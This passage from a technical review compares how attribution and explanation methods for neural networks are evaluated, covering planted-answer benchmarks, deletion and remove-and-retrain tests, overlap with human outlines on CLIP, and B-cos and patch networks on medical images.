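The scores for ProtoPNet, however, were partly wrong. Hesse and colleagues had reported a correctness of 0.24, which corresponds to a rank correlation of −0.52 and would mean that the explanation tended to rank the parts in reverse order. In *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024) found an error in the published code. Correcting it raised correctness to 0.75 and contrastivity from 0.46 to 0.56.

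Opłatek and colleagues also objected to scoring the boxes. The benchmark filled each box with the highest similarity inside it, so one box that covered nearly a whole bird gave the eyes an importance of 333 when the underlying similarity map gave them 0. They scored the similarity maps instead:

| ProtoPNet on FunnyBirds | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, as first published | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
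| Boxes, corrected code | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Similarity maps, corrected code | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The completeness scores and means in the last two rows are calculated from the individual scores in the erratum. ProtoPNet's correctness score went from the lowest in the benchmark to the highest. The next best combination, RISE on ViT-B, scored 0.79. ProtoPNet's contrastivity remains low, so the maps for two species often don't emphasise the parts that distinguish them.

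Correctness also depends heavily on the underlying network. In Opłatek and colleagues' own version of the experiment, which predates the corrected code, correctness with similarity maps was 0.73 on ResNet-50 but 0.48 on VGG19 and 0.49 on DenseNet-169, about what a random ranking would get. A sum over prototypes can therefore be exact even when the accompanying picture shows the evidence in the wrong place.

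### Planted motifs in graphs

The clearest recent result in favour of model-inherent attribution comes from graph neural networks. Groß and colleagues built B-cos versions of a network in which each node repeatedly adds its neighbours' features to its own and transforms the result. Addition is linear, so the output is still an exact sum over the nodes' original features.

Three of the datasets come with a known set of important nodes. In the first, each random graph contains five extra nodes connected as either a house or a ring, and the network classifies the graph by that shape. The second consists of molecules with a planted ring of six carbon atoms and two halogen atoms. The class depends on which halogen it is and how far apart the two halogen atoms are, so the network needs both the atoms and the connections. The third divides handwritten digits into small regions, and the regions that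 make up the digit count as important.

If $k$ nodes are important, the test takes the $k$ nodes with the highest attribution and divides the number of nodes in both sets by the number in either. If the top five nodes include four of the five nodes in a house, the score is $4/6$, or about 0.67.

| Overlap with the planted nodes | Integrated Gradients, conventional network | GNNExplainer, conventional network | GSAT | B-cos network, own sum |
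|---|---|---|---|---|
| House or ring | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Halogens in a molecule | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.91 |

GNNExplainer is a post-hoc method that searches for the edges that matter most, while GSAT trains a network to select its own evidence. GSAT's scores show that an explanation built into a network does not necessarily match the planted nodes. The B-cos maps also took only about 1 millisecond per graph to compute, compared with 61 to 78 milliseconds for Integrated Gradients. On two real chemical datasets, the B-cos networks' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 6 and 8 points lower than those of conventional networks.

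Alignment again seems to matter more than exactness. The map's agreement with the planted nodes rose steadily as Groß and colleagues increased $B$ from 1 to 3. They measured agreement differently in this experiment, as the chance that an important node outranks an unimportant one. That chance reached about 95% at $B=2$ and nearly 100% at $B=3$.

These scores measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, as Groß and colleagues point out. A conventional network might use only some of the five nodes to tell a house from a ring, and a faithful map of that network would score lower. An empty region can help distinguish a 3 from an 8, but the test counts it as unimportant. Because the post-hoc methods were applied to conventional networks, the comparison also can't separate the effect of the B-cos network from that of its explanation. It shows that the combination identifies the planted nodes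 much better, which is useful to someone choosing a whole system.

### From planted answers to natural data

A network can learn to use something other than the evidence planted in its data. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) created tables with 20 columns, only five or six of which affected the label, and trained networks on them. On the harder tables, the networks fitted the training labels perfectly, including random errors, but classified only about 85% of new rows correctly. They may well have used irrelevant columns to memorise the errors. The test counts an attribution to such a column as a mistake, although it could accurately describe the network.

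Katakam's method multiplies the gradient by a matrix that summarises gradients over the training data, which suppresses directions that rarely matter. On a table whose label depended nonlinearly on five columns, it assigned 24% of the attribution to irrelevant columns, compared with 45% for Integrated Gradients and 46% for Input×Gradient. It recovered the five relevant columns better, but the filtering could also hide a network's actual use of irrelevant columns.

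The advantage did not carry over to real data. On records of incomes and credit card defaults, Katakam ranked the columns by average attribution, blanked out the highest-ranked ones and retrained the network. The five methods were nearly tied, and the one that had led on the artificial tables came last on the income data. The two results do not contradict each other, because the second test measures how well a method ranks columns by average importance rather than how well it explains a single row.

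Results on FunnyBirds may also fail to carry over to natural images. Hesse and colleagues tried realistic backgrounds and textured parts, and found that the networks learned to ignore them and the results hardly changed. In natural photographs, though, backgrounds often help predict the class, so a network can learn to use them. Certain beaks, plumage and habitats also tend to occur together in real birds, while the artificial species combine their parts at random. The methods rank differently on VGG16 and ResNet-50 even with the same artificial birds, so their order could easily change on real ones. Hesse and colleagues recommend using their benchmark alongside tests on natural images, where the right answer is not known.

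## Deletion tests

Researchers test maps on natural images by deleting pixels, because they can't re-render a photographed bird without its beak as they can an artificial one. If a map ranks the parts of a photograph correctly, deleting the top-ranked parts should lower the logit more than deleting others. These tests don't require a planted answer, which is one reason they are widely used to measure faithfulness.

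### Deletion and insertion curves

To draw a deletion curve, the experimenter replaces pixels with a baseline value, starting with those with the highest attribution, and records the output after each step. A low average output is good because it means the output fell early. For an insertion curve, the experimenter starts from an image of only baseline values and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high average is good. Some studies record the logit of the class and others its probability.

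Take the linear model $f(x)=5x_1+2x_2+x_3$ at the point $(1,4,2)$. The contributions are 5, 8 and 2, and the logit is 15. Input×Gradient ranks $x_2$ first, while the plain gradient ranks $x_1$ first because it has the largest weight. With 0 as the baseline value, the curves are:

| Order of deletion or insertion | Deletion curve | Average | Insertion curve | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient: $x_2,x_1,x_3$ | 15, 7, 2, 0 | 6 | 0, 8, 13, 15 | 9 |
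| Plain gradient: $x_1,x_2,x_3$ | 15, 10, 2, 0 | 6.75 | 0, 5, 13, 15 | 8.25 |

Input×Gradient gets the best score on both curves. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove that this holds for every linear model with a zero baseline, and that Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE share the best score.

If the experimenter instead darkens each pixel by a random amount that averages 0.5, rather than setting it to 0, the expected drops are 2.5, 1 and 0.5, half the weights. The plain gradient's order then gives a deletion average of 12.5 and Input×Gradient's gives about 12.9, so the plain gradient now wins. Picard and colleagues also give a general proof that the gradient and SmoothGrad score best under noise, but it contains a sign error. The noise they specify brightens pixels on average, which gives the gradient's order the worst score. Their result holds for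 noise that darkens pixels. Either way, the best-scoring method depends on how the pixels are changed, even for a model simple enough that everyone agrees on its contributions.

### How the baseline value reorders the methods

The same thing happens in deep networks. Picard and colleagues computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. As baselines, they replaced pixels with noise, constant colours, the average of the surrounding region, shuffled pixels, and versions of the image that keep only some of its frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed considerably from one baseline to another, and it was just as unstable on a vision transformer. Researchers could therefore choose a baseline that favours their own method.

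Insertion rankings on the ResNet-50 hardly depended on the baseline, but Picard and colleagues argue that this is not a reason to prefer them. They measured how unfamiliar each altered image was to the network by the distance between its features and those of the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly normal ones. An insertion curve begins with a blank picture, so maps score well if they quickly make the picture look normal again.

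A good baseline should remove information without making the image unlike the training data, and none of the usual baselines did both. Those that removed the most information also took the images furthest from the training data. For many baselines, the network confidently predicted some class from an image containing only the baseline, so these baselines were not neutral.

Filling deleted regions with realistic content can give a correct attribution map a bad score. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct map ranks the snow highest, so the deletion test removes it first. If a generative model then fills the gap with more snow, the logit stays high, which lowers the map's score.

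Picard and colleagues instead search for an image that makes all the activations just before the network's last layer zero. Using this image as the baseline removes information with less distortion than the other baselines do, but each network needs its own image, and the search may not find the best one. They also subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score, a remedy proposed in earlier work, and found that the resulting ranking still depended on the baseline.

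### Remove and retrain

A deletion curve can fall because the image lost evidence or because the network wasn't trained on images with deleted pixels. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to separate these two causes. The experimenter uses one attribution method to delete, say, the top tenth of the pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy, then repeats the procedure with larger shares. Because the new network was trained on images with deleted pixels, a drop in accuracy should mean that those pixels held information it couldn't get from the remaining ones.

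But the attributions explain the original network, while ROAR measures the accuracy of a new network, trained separately for each attribution method. Suppose an image contains two pieces of evidence, either of which is enough to classify it, and the original network uses only one. A faithful map highlights that piece, so it is deleted, the new network learns to use the other, and accuracy stays high. ROAR therefore gives the faithful map a poor score.

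The holes can also give away the answer. If an attribution method outlines every dog perfectly, the altered training images contain blank areas in the shape of dogs. A new network can learn to recognise the outline, so again a good map leads to a small drop in accuracy. In 2022, Yao Rong and colleagues described this leak in terms of mutual information. If $M$ is the mask and $C$ the class, the mask reveals

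$$I(C;M)=H(M)-H(M\mid C),$$

where $H(M)$ is the uncertainty about the mask and $H(M\mid C)$ is what remains once the class is known. With two equally common classes, and masks that always cover the left half for one and the right half for the other, $H(M)$ is 1 bit and $H(M\mid C)$ is 0. The mask alone then identifies the class. Katakam's retraining test on income records avoided this particular leak because it blanked the same columns in every row.

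### The in-domain single-deletion score

In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), who had earlier created FunnyBirds, present a test for natural images that needs one adapted network instead of many. They divide each photograph into a 4 by 4 grid of patches and delete only one patch at a time, by setting it to zero after the usual normalisation.

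The test uses a trained network that has been trained for 30 more epochs on ImageNet, with one randomly chosen patch deleted from half the training images. It compares the network's output on the intact photograph with its output on each of the 16 versions that lack a patch, so intact and damaged images have equal weight, as they did in training. Because the patch is chosen at random, the mask $M$ is independent of the class $C$, so $H(M\mid C)=H(M)$ and the mask carries no information about the class. The choice doesn't depend on any attribution method either, so the same network can be used to test all of them.

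For photograph $x_n$, let $x_n^{(m)}$ be the version without patch $m$, and let $A_{n,m}$ be the sum of the attributions inside that patch. The in-domain single-deletion score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Big(\big(A_{n,m}\big)_{m=1}^{16},\ \big(f(x_n)-f(x_n^{(m)})\big)_{m=1}^{16}\Big),$$

where $r$ is the Spearman rank correlation. It is 1 if the attributions rank the patches in the same order as the drops in the logit, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. With only four patches, drops of 4, 2, 1 and −1, and attributions of 5, 1, 3 and 0, the map swaps the middle two patches and scores 0.8.

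Ranks also allow comparisons between networks. Doubling all of a network's logits doubles every drop but leaves the order the same. A deletion curve drawn from probabilities would change, however. In a two-class problem, a logit lead of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 and a lead of 4 gives 0.98, so the more confident network's curve stays high for longer even though it uses the same evidence.

An earlier way to even out the starting points of deletion curves was to test only selected images. *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2023) introduced B-cos transformers, which supply positions through the attention weights instead of adding position vectors, so the contribution map covers the whole logit. According to Hesse and colleagues, the paper's deletion test used only the 250 images that a model classified correctly with the most confidence. Such easy images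 may not represent the rest.

The extra training changes the network, so the scores strictly describe the adapted version. The change seems small. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.1% to 76.9%, and the B-cos ResNet-50's fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. The probability of the correct class differed by 0.049 on average between the original and adapted ResNet-50, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG16. When Hesse and colleagues deleted the most damaging patch from each image, the adapted ResNet-50 classified 54.0% of the images correctly, up from 41.9%. The B-cos network improved only from 34.1% to 38.3%, so it may still be less adapted to missing patches than the others.

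In this test, the baseline value made little difference. Hesse and colleagues repeated the training and the test with random colours and with a blurred copy of the image, and the resulting rankings correlated at 0.99 and 0.96 with the ranking for a zero baseline. Picard and colleagues saw much larger changes, probably both because their networks had not been trained with holes and because they deleted many pixels instead of one patch. Changing the grid to 4 or 64 patches also left the ranking mostly unchanged, but with 64 patches most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to tell apart.

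### Results for 23 attribution methods

Hesse and colleagues compared 23 methods in all. Most of the results below are for the same ResNet-50. They cover the new test and two older ones. Higher is better in every column, but the first column uses a different scale from the others.

| Attribution | Deleting more and more patches | Deleting one patch, original network | Deleting one patch, adapted network |
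|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients from random colours | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| The same without signs | 0.273 | 0.209 | 0.125 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Plain gradient, without signs | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.070 |
| B-cos ResNet-50, own sum | – | – | 0.314 |
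| BagNet, own sum | – | – | 0.797 |

Hesse and colleagues conclude that intrinsically explainable models outperform standard ones by a large margin. This is clearly true of BagNet, which scores more than three times as high as the best post-hoc method, but the B-cos network leads by only about 0.06. Like some of the mosaic comparisons, this one also changes both the network and the explanation. Scores for post-hoc methods on the B-cos network would show how much of its lead comes from the network's own sum.

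The older tests favour Grad-CAM and its relatives. In the adapted network, however, Integrated Gradients from random colours scores slightly higher than Grad-CAM and much higher than RISE. It also scores higher than Integrated Gradients from zero, even though the test replaces deleted patches with zero, so a method gains little from using the same baseline value as the test. Adding SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients from zero lowers the score from 0.196 to 0.049.

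Discarding the signs of the attributions halves the score of the best post-hoc method. Deleting a patch with a contribution of −5 should raise the logit, but a map without signs can rank that patch as the strongest support. Earlier studies had found the opposite, and the first column shows why. The map without signs does better when the test deletes many patches in sequence, using a map of the intact photograph. When Hesse and colleagues recomputed the attributions after each deletion, the signed versions of Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients became the best methods in that test as well. They suggest that signs are informative about small changes to the image, while the size of an attribution matters more once most of the image is gone.

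More accurate models tended to score lower. Deeper and wider ResNets had lower scores with most methods. Removing batch normalisation raised the score of every method tested, and removing the remaining biases raised almost all the scores again, while accuracy fell from 76.9% to 75.1% and then to 73.3%. The higher scores are consistent with the argument for removing biases from B-cos networks. Computing attributions for the probability instead of the logit gave nearly every method a worse score.

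The trade-off is a tendency among a fairly small set of networks, and the B-cos ResNet-50 is a partial exception. It is about one point less accurate than the conventional ResNet-50 but scores higher than any post-hoc method on the conventional network.

The B-cos lead looks less general in a rerun of the test. In *DECAF*, Lei You (2026) scored Integrated Gradients, with random colours as the baseline, on the photographs that each network classified correctly. The method scored 0.494 on VGG16, 0.252 on ResNet-50 and 0.137 on the transformer ViT-B. The ResNet-50 score is almost the same as the original 0.255, so the two sets of results seem comparable. An ordinary post-hoc method on VGG16 therefore scored well above the B-cos ResNet-50's own sum. VGG16 is about four points less accurate than the B-cos network, but the choice of conventional network can still matter more than the choice between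 a model-inherent and a post-hoc map.

### Comparing explainers across architectures

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) hypothesize that an explanation is more faithful the more directly it is based on the operations the model uses to decide. This is close to the claim for model-inherent attribution. They tested it on semiconductor wafer maps, small pictures that show which chips failed, with nine classes of defect pattern.

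Jia and colleagues paired each network with the explainer they considered most natural for it, and deleted pixels by setting them to 0. On a wafer map, 0 means that there is no chip at that position, so this baseline is better justified here than on photographs. Lower scores are better in the next table. For Swin with the zero baseline, they report 0.440 in one place and 0.432 in another, without explaining the difference.

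| Average of the deletion curve | Natural explainer, zero | Natural explainer, blur | RISE, zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.093 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ResNet-18 with added attention, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.130 |

When deleted pixels are replaced with zeros, attention rollout on the ViT looks far more faithful than Grad-CAM on the other networks, and it led with all three random seeds. When the pixels are blurred instead, that lead disappears and the ResNet comes first. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a compact defect leaves some of it visible, which penalises a map that correctly picks out a few pixels.

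The result weakly supports reading attributions from a model's own operations. Attention rollout ignores the vectors that attention moves, so it isn't a sum the model computes. In a ResNet, Grad-CAM is much closer to the network's own final sum, though Jia and colleagues treat it as an indirect proxy.

The resolution of the maps may explain much of the gap. The ViT divides a 64 by 64 wafer map into 256 patches, whereas Swin's last grid has only 2 by 2 positions. Four values are too few for Grad-CAM to rank pixels well, however faithful those values are. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that directness and resolution vary together in their networks. They also compare probabilities across architectures, which the rank-based score was designed to avoid. Differences in the networks' confidence are unlikely to be the main cause of the gap, though, because RISE gave all four networks similar scores.

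RISE had by far the best results on the wafers, but it needed 4,000 forward passes per image. On MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of industrial products, it did worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks where Grad-CAM was applied. For the ResNet, the deletion averages were 0.413 for Grad-CAM and 0.886 for RISE. RISE still did worse with finer masks. The images in this experiment all showed defects, and the networks only had to tell defective products from good ones. A product may still look defective when parts of its picture are missing, which could keep the curves high whichever pixels are deleted.

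On the same photographs, attention rollout had the worst deletion score of the four natural explainers but the best overlap with the defects people had outlined. The study used a single training run per network for these photographs, and Jia and colleagues present it as exploratory.

### What happens during the deletion

A deletion score measures how much the network's output changes but doesn't explain what the change means. DECAF, You's method, tracks the change in stages. It takes two versions of an image, one intact and one missing a patch, and starts both from the same uninformative state, such as a heavy blur. It then reveals both step by step and records the difference between the network's outputs for them. The final difference, $d$, is the ordinary effect of deleting the patch.

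The method sorts the differences along the way by comparing them with $d$. If $d$ is large enough to matter, differences with the same sign as $d$ count as evidence and those with the opposite sign count as contradiction. If $d$ is close to zero, all the differences count as fragility. For example, if $d$ is positive, differences of −1, 1 and 2 give an evidence score of 1 and a contradiction score of about 0.33, each averaged over all three differences. Differences of 1, −1 and 0 give a fragility score of about 0.67, although deleting the patch from the full image has no effect.

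The comparison used 72 networks and photographs whose backgrounds had been swapped. Revealing the images region by region, instead of sharpening each whole image at once, raised the total reaction by almost 80%, even though the end points were identical. Evidence barely changed, while fragility more than quadrupled. The two procedures also ranked the networks very differently by total reaction, with rank correlations of 0.17 and 0.26 for two types of background change. The rankings by evidence alone were more similar, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.77.

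A conventional deletion curve is also measured on many partly deleted images, so these results suggest that much of its shape may come from how the network reacts to incomplete images. This could help explain why the ranking of the methods is so unstable. However, the categories describe these reactions without explaining them, since fragility can come from unfamiliar images or from a prediction that was already uncertain.

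### Do deletion tests favour perturbation methods?

Occlusion that deletes the same 16 patches and fills them with the same value computes exactly the drops that the in-domain score uses as the correct answer. By definition, it would score 1 on any network, unless all the drops were equal.

A method can easily lose this advantage. In You's tests, a variant that used the same drops without their signs scored only 0.371 on average over ResNet-50, VGG16 and ViT-B, and 0.06 on ViT-B alone. The missing signs caused the entire decline in score, so patches that lower the logit must be common, at least in the transformer.

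KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by deleting many of the same patches together, scored 0.447. You's paper lists it separately because it queries the deletions that define the right answer. DECAF's ImageNet scores, 0.36 to 0.38, should be read with similar caution because its last stage uses the same deletions. RISE, which uses random masks of a different shape, scored 0.179, lower than Integrated Gradients with either reference.

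The advantage also depends on how parts of the image are deleted. A repeat of the comparison on FunnyBirds replaced bird parts with inpainted content or background texture instead of the fill that the methods had used. KernelSHAP scored 0.299, about the same as RISE at 0.302 and not far above Integrated Gradients at 0.271. DECAF with nine stages reached 0.406, which is better evidence for DECAF than the ImageNet result. Deletion tests mostly favor methods that measure nearly the same thing as the test, and many perturbation methods don't.

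Model-inherent maps do not use deletions at all, so their success needs another explanation. For a dynamic linear model, let $x'$ be the image $x$ with one patch set to zero. Then

$$f(x)-f(x')=W(x)(x-x')+\big(W(x)-W(x')\big)x'.$$

The first term on the right is the patch's contribution in the network's own sum. The other term comes from the change in the weights on the rest of the image when the patch is deleted. If those weights stayed the same, the contribution map would predict every drop exactly. The B-cos network's score of 0.314 is far from a perfect match, so deleting a patch must often change the other weights enough to reorder the drops.

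BagNet scores so well because its design nearly rules out such changes, which also helped it on FunnyBirds. Its windows are at most 33 pixels wide and the deleted patches are 56 pixels wide, so deleting a patch affects only the windows that overlap it.

So when a model-inherent map scores best on this test, the network's parts act more independently of one another, and the map better predicts the effect of deleting one. But a map can describe the sum exactly and still do badly on the test. In the earlier example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$, $x_2$ received no credit in the network's own sum, although deleting $x_2$ lowers the output as much as deleting $x_1$.

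## Agreement with human annotation, and studies with users

Deletion tests compare an attribution map with changes in the network's output. Many studies instead compare the map with an outline a person has drawn around the object, and count the map as good if the two overlap. The outline marks where the object is and contains no information about the network, so overlap measures plausibility. It supports faithfulness only if there is separate reason to think the network uses the object.

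That reason does not apply to CLIP on the Waterbirds photographs, where the model often relies on the background. If a lake in the background leads it to classify a land bird as a water bird, a faithful map for "water bird" highlights the lake. Suppose the bird fills 20 of 100 patches, and the map marks 5 patches of bird and 30 of lake. Overlap is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the number of patches in both the map and the bird's outline divided by the number in either, which here is $5/50$, or 10%. A map that covered only the bird would score close to 100% but would misrepresent what the network relied on.

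As with the planted graph nodes, scoring against an outline can penalise a faithful map if the network uses only part of the object, such as a dog's face.

### Outlines on ordinary photographs

Gandelsman and colleagues decomposed CLIP's output into a sum of direct contributions from each image patch. They tested this decomposition on ImageNet-segmentation, a set of 4,276 photographs with outlined objects. For each photograph, they computed a heatmap for the phrase "An image of a" followed by the class name, then applied a threshold to separate object from background. They scored the results with three metrics. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels labeled correctly. Mean IoU measures overlap with the correct regions, averaged over object and background. Mean average precision needs no threshold and is high when the object's pixels score higher than the rest.

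| Method, applied to CLIP | Pixel accuracy (%) | Mean IoU (%) | Mean average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 52.81 | 33.57 | 54.37 |
| Partial LRP | 61.49 | 40.71 | 72.29 |
| Attention rollout | 60.63 | 40.64 | 74.47 |
| Raw attention | 65.67 | 43.83 | 76.05 |
| Grad-CAM | 70.27 | 44.50 | 70.30 |
| Method by Chefer and colleagues | 69.21 | 47.47 | 78.29 |
| CLIP's own sum over patches | 75.21 | 54.50 | 81.61 |

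The network's own sum scores highest on all three measures, 3 to 7 points above the best competitor. Unlike most of the mosaic comparisons, this one applies every method to the same kind of model, so the lead is due to the explanation method. The early form of LRP tested here did barely better than chance. Marking half the pixels at random would give a pixel accuracy of 50% and a mean IoU of about a third, unless the objects were very small or very large.

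The test does little to measure whether a map is specific to a class. Attention rollout gives the same map for every class and scored at chance on mosaics, yet it has a higher average precision than Grad-CAM here. When a photograph has one main object, a map can score well by highlighting whatever stands out. It is also unclear whether Gandelsman and colleagues subtracted the average class map for the other methods, as they did for their own.

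Bu and Gandelsman tested their maps for the ResNet version of CLIP on PASCAL Context, a harder dataset that requires labelling many kinds of objects and surroundings in one picture. The maps reached a mean IoU of 26.2%, compared with 22.8% for MaskCLIP, an earlier method, on the same network. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because the task has many more classes. The best method for the transformer version of CLIP reached 40.1%.

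The highest-scoring maps also combine the decomposition with neuron activations. For each class, Bu and Gandelsman pick the 20,000 pairs of a neuron and an attention head that best match the class name. They multiply the neuron's activation map by the head's contribution map and add up the products. The head maps alone scored 24.7%. Multiplying by the activations improved the overlap, but the products no longer add up to CLIP's output. That is reasonable for a tool that segments pictures, but it shows that improving overlap can make a map a worse account of the model.

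*Playing the Network Backward* tested a new variant of LRP, a post-hoc method, on a ViT-B classifier, using 565 photographs with pixel-level outlines. Its temperature setting controls how narrowly it concentrates relevance on the strongest inputs. With settings chosen for localisation, it placed 71.1% of its positive attribution inside the outline, compared with 64.4% for the best existing methods (including AttnLRP), 61.5% for the method by Chefer and colleagues, and 41.1% for the plain gradient.

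But AttnLRP did better when the researchers deleted the highest-ranked pixels. Its average score over the first 20% of deletions was 6.43, against 7.48 for the new method, where lower is better. Choosing the new method's settings for faithfulness instead lowered its score to 6.78. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 reduced the share of the map inside the outline from 72% to 46%, because the map spread to surroundings that the network had used. Tuning the method only to match outlines would have left those surroundings out of the map.

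The 2023 comparison on CLIP includes neither AttnLRP nor this new variant, so it is not known how far CLIP's own sum leads the best current post-hoc methods.

### Patches that match the background better than the object

A simpler way to get a heatmap from a vision transformer is to decode each patch's state as if it were the class token. In CLIP, this means projecting that state into the shared space and comparing it with the embedding of "a photo of a cat". If the transformer has recognised the cat, the patches on the cat ought to match the phrase best.

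In CLIP, attributions from the model's own decomposition usually match human annotation worst. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) compared the average scores of object and background patches in each photograph in PartImageNet++, a collection with outlined objects. In OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16, the object scored higher in only 2.0% of the photographs. The figure was between 1.5% and 22.5% for all 26 tested models that learned to match images with captions, including one trained with SigLIP's loss instead of CLIP's.

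In 19 of the 25 classifiers trained on labels, the object's patches scored higher than the background's in more than two thirds of the photographs, as expected. Four others were strongly inverted, with the object's patches scoring higher in only 1.4% to 14.4% of photographs, although these models classified well. The pattern can also vary within one model. In the second-to-last layer of the large DINOv2 model, it was inverted for animals, while for other objects the object and background patches scored about the same.

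A model can classify an image correctly even when the scores decoded from its patches look wrong. For example, three patches might hold evidence of 4, 1 and 1 for "cat", with the 4 on the cat. One attention layer adds $\alpha$ times the total, 6, to every token, including a class token that starts at 0, and the final layer divides by $\alpha$. The class token's score is $6\alpha/\alpha=6$ for any $\alpha$, but the cat patch decodes to $(4+6\alpha)/\alpha$, which changes with $\alpha$.

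| | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=-1$ | $\alpha=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, from the class token | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Decoded score of the cat patch | 10 | 2 | 6.04 |
| Decoded score of each background patch | 7 | 5 | 6.01 |
| Contribution of the cat patch to the output | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Contribution of each background patch | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With $\alpha=-1$ the model stores evidence in the patches with the opposite sign to the one the final layer uses, and attention reverses the sign on the way to the class token. Schaffer and colleagues prove a general version of this for a toy transformer with one attention layer. In all three cases the toy model computes the best possible classifier and gives identical outputs, so training on the outputs doesn't favor any of them. In their experiments with small transformers on artificial images, the proportion of noise in the object and background made one pattern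 more likely, but different random starting points could still lead to different patterns on the same data. The toy model shows that inversion can occur without making the classifier worse, but it doesn't explain why CLIP in particular ends up inverted.

The CLIP decomposition measures the kind of quantity in the last two rows of the table. Its terms include the attention step, including any change of sign on the way to the class token. Decoding the patch omits that step, so the sum of these terms can mark the object while the patches themselves match the background. The two groups studied similar models, OpenCLIP transformers trained on two billion captioned web images. In the ViT-L versions, the object's patches scored higher in only about 3% of the photographs.

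A decoded patch therefore shows what the patch's state resembles, which may differ from what the patch contributes. Schaffer and colleagues recommend checking each model before relying on such maps. Earlier researchers treated the inversion in CLIP as a defect and changed the last attention layer to remove it. That may help for segmenting pictures, but the resulting map no longer describes the original model.

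### Chest X-rays

In medicine, maps that agree with experts are useful because a doctor has to check the prediction against the scan. In 2022, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues tested this agreement with CheXlocalize, a set of chest X-rays on which radiologists had outlined ten conditions. The Decoder's *Clinical AI* reports that all seven saliency methods in the study located the conditions less well than radiologists did, whichever diagnostic model they explained. The researchers suspected that this was partly because the maps were coarse, since software stretches a grid of 14 by 14 values over an image about 2,000 pixels wide. A poor match could also mean that the diagnostic model relied on the wrong part of the image and the map showed this correctly.

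*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier network that sometimes detected pneumonia from the small metal "L" or "R" that marks the side of the body on an X-ray.

Their own network cuts an X-ray into 64 separate squares, scores each one on its own and averages the scores. BagNet is similar but less strict, because its patches overlap. They compared their network with a conventional one of the same design that saw the whole image, and trained both on the same 223,414 X-rays, without outlines. The loss in accuracy was negligible: the chance of ranking a random patient with a condition above one without it was 0.907 for the patch network and 0.908 for the conventional one.

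On CheXlocalize, the highest point of the patch network's map fell inside the radiologists' outline in 48.5% of cases, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM on the conventional network. The patch network's map still missed more than half the time, but its misses are easier to interpret. If the square with the metal "L" has a high score, that square alone produced the score, whereas a bright spot on a Grad-CAM map could reflect information from elsewhere in the image.

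### B-cos networks on medical images

*On the Suitability of B-cos Networks for the Medical Domain* (Rio-Torto, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024) tests B-cos networks on images of skin lesions, retinas and cervical cells, and on chest X-rays. It compares the network's own map with four post-hoc methods: the plain gradient, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. Experts drew boxes around the abnormalities in the chest X-rays, so these images allow a comparison with human annotation as well as tests of faithfulness and stability. The next table gives the results for DenseNet-121 networks. Its first two columns show the best post-hoc method for each measure.

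| Chest X-rays | Best post-hoc, conventional network | Best post-hoc, B-cos network | B-cos network's own map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive attribution inside the expert's box (higher is better) | 0.137 | 0.237 | 0.287 |
| Output as top-ranked regions disappear (lower is better) | 9.13 | 4.56 | 5.04 |
| Correlation of attributions with changes in output (higher is better) | 0.119 | 0.093 | 0.066 |
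| Largest change in the map after a slight change to the image (lower is better) | 1.00 | 2.58 | 13.2 |

The B-cos network's own map agrees best with the experts' boxes. Applying Grad-CAM to a B-cos network instead of the conventional one already gives two thirds of the improvement, which fits the pattern on mosaics. On the other three measures, a post-hoc method on the same B-cos network does better than the network's own map, which is by far the least stable. Picking the best of four competitors for each measure slightly favours the post-hoc methods.

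According to the paper's text, B-cos maps correlated better with changes in the output on every medical dataset except chest X-rays. In the paper's table, however, they beat the best post-hoc method on that measure only for cervical cells.

The own map's lead was also much smaller on mosaics of medical images than on mosaics of ImageNet photographs. With networks pretrained on ImageNet, the B-cos network's own map scored about 2.5 points higher than Grad-CAM on the conventional network for skin lesions and retinas, but 6.6 points lower for cervical cells. Rio-Torto and colleagues tested at most 100 images per dataset, all classified correctly by every model, so differences this small may not be meaningful. They conclude that B-cos maps are more localised but not clearly better overall. The B-cos networks also took about twice as long to train and needed twice the memory.

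### Lesions in the retina

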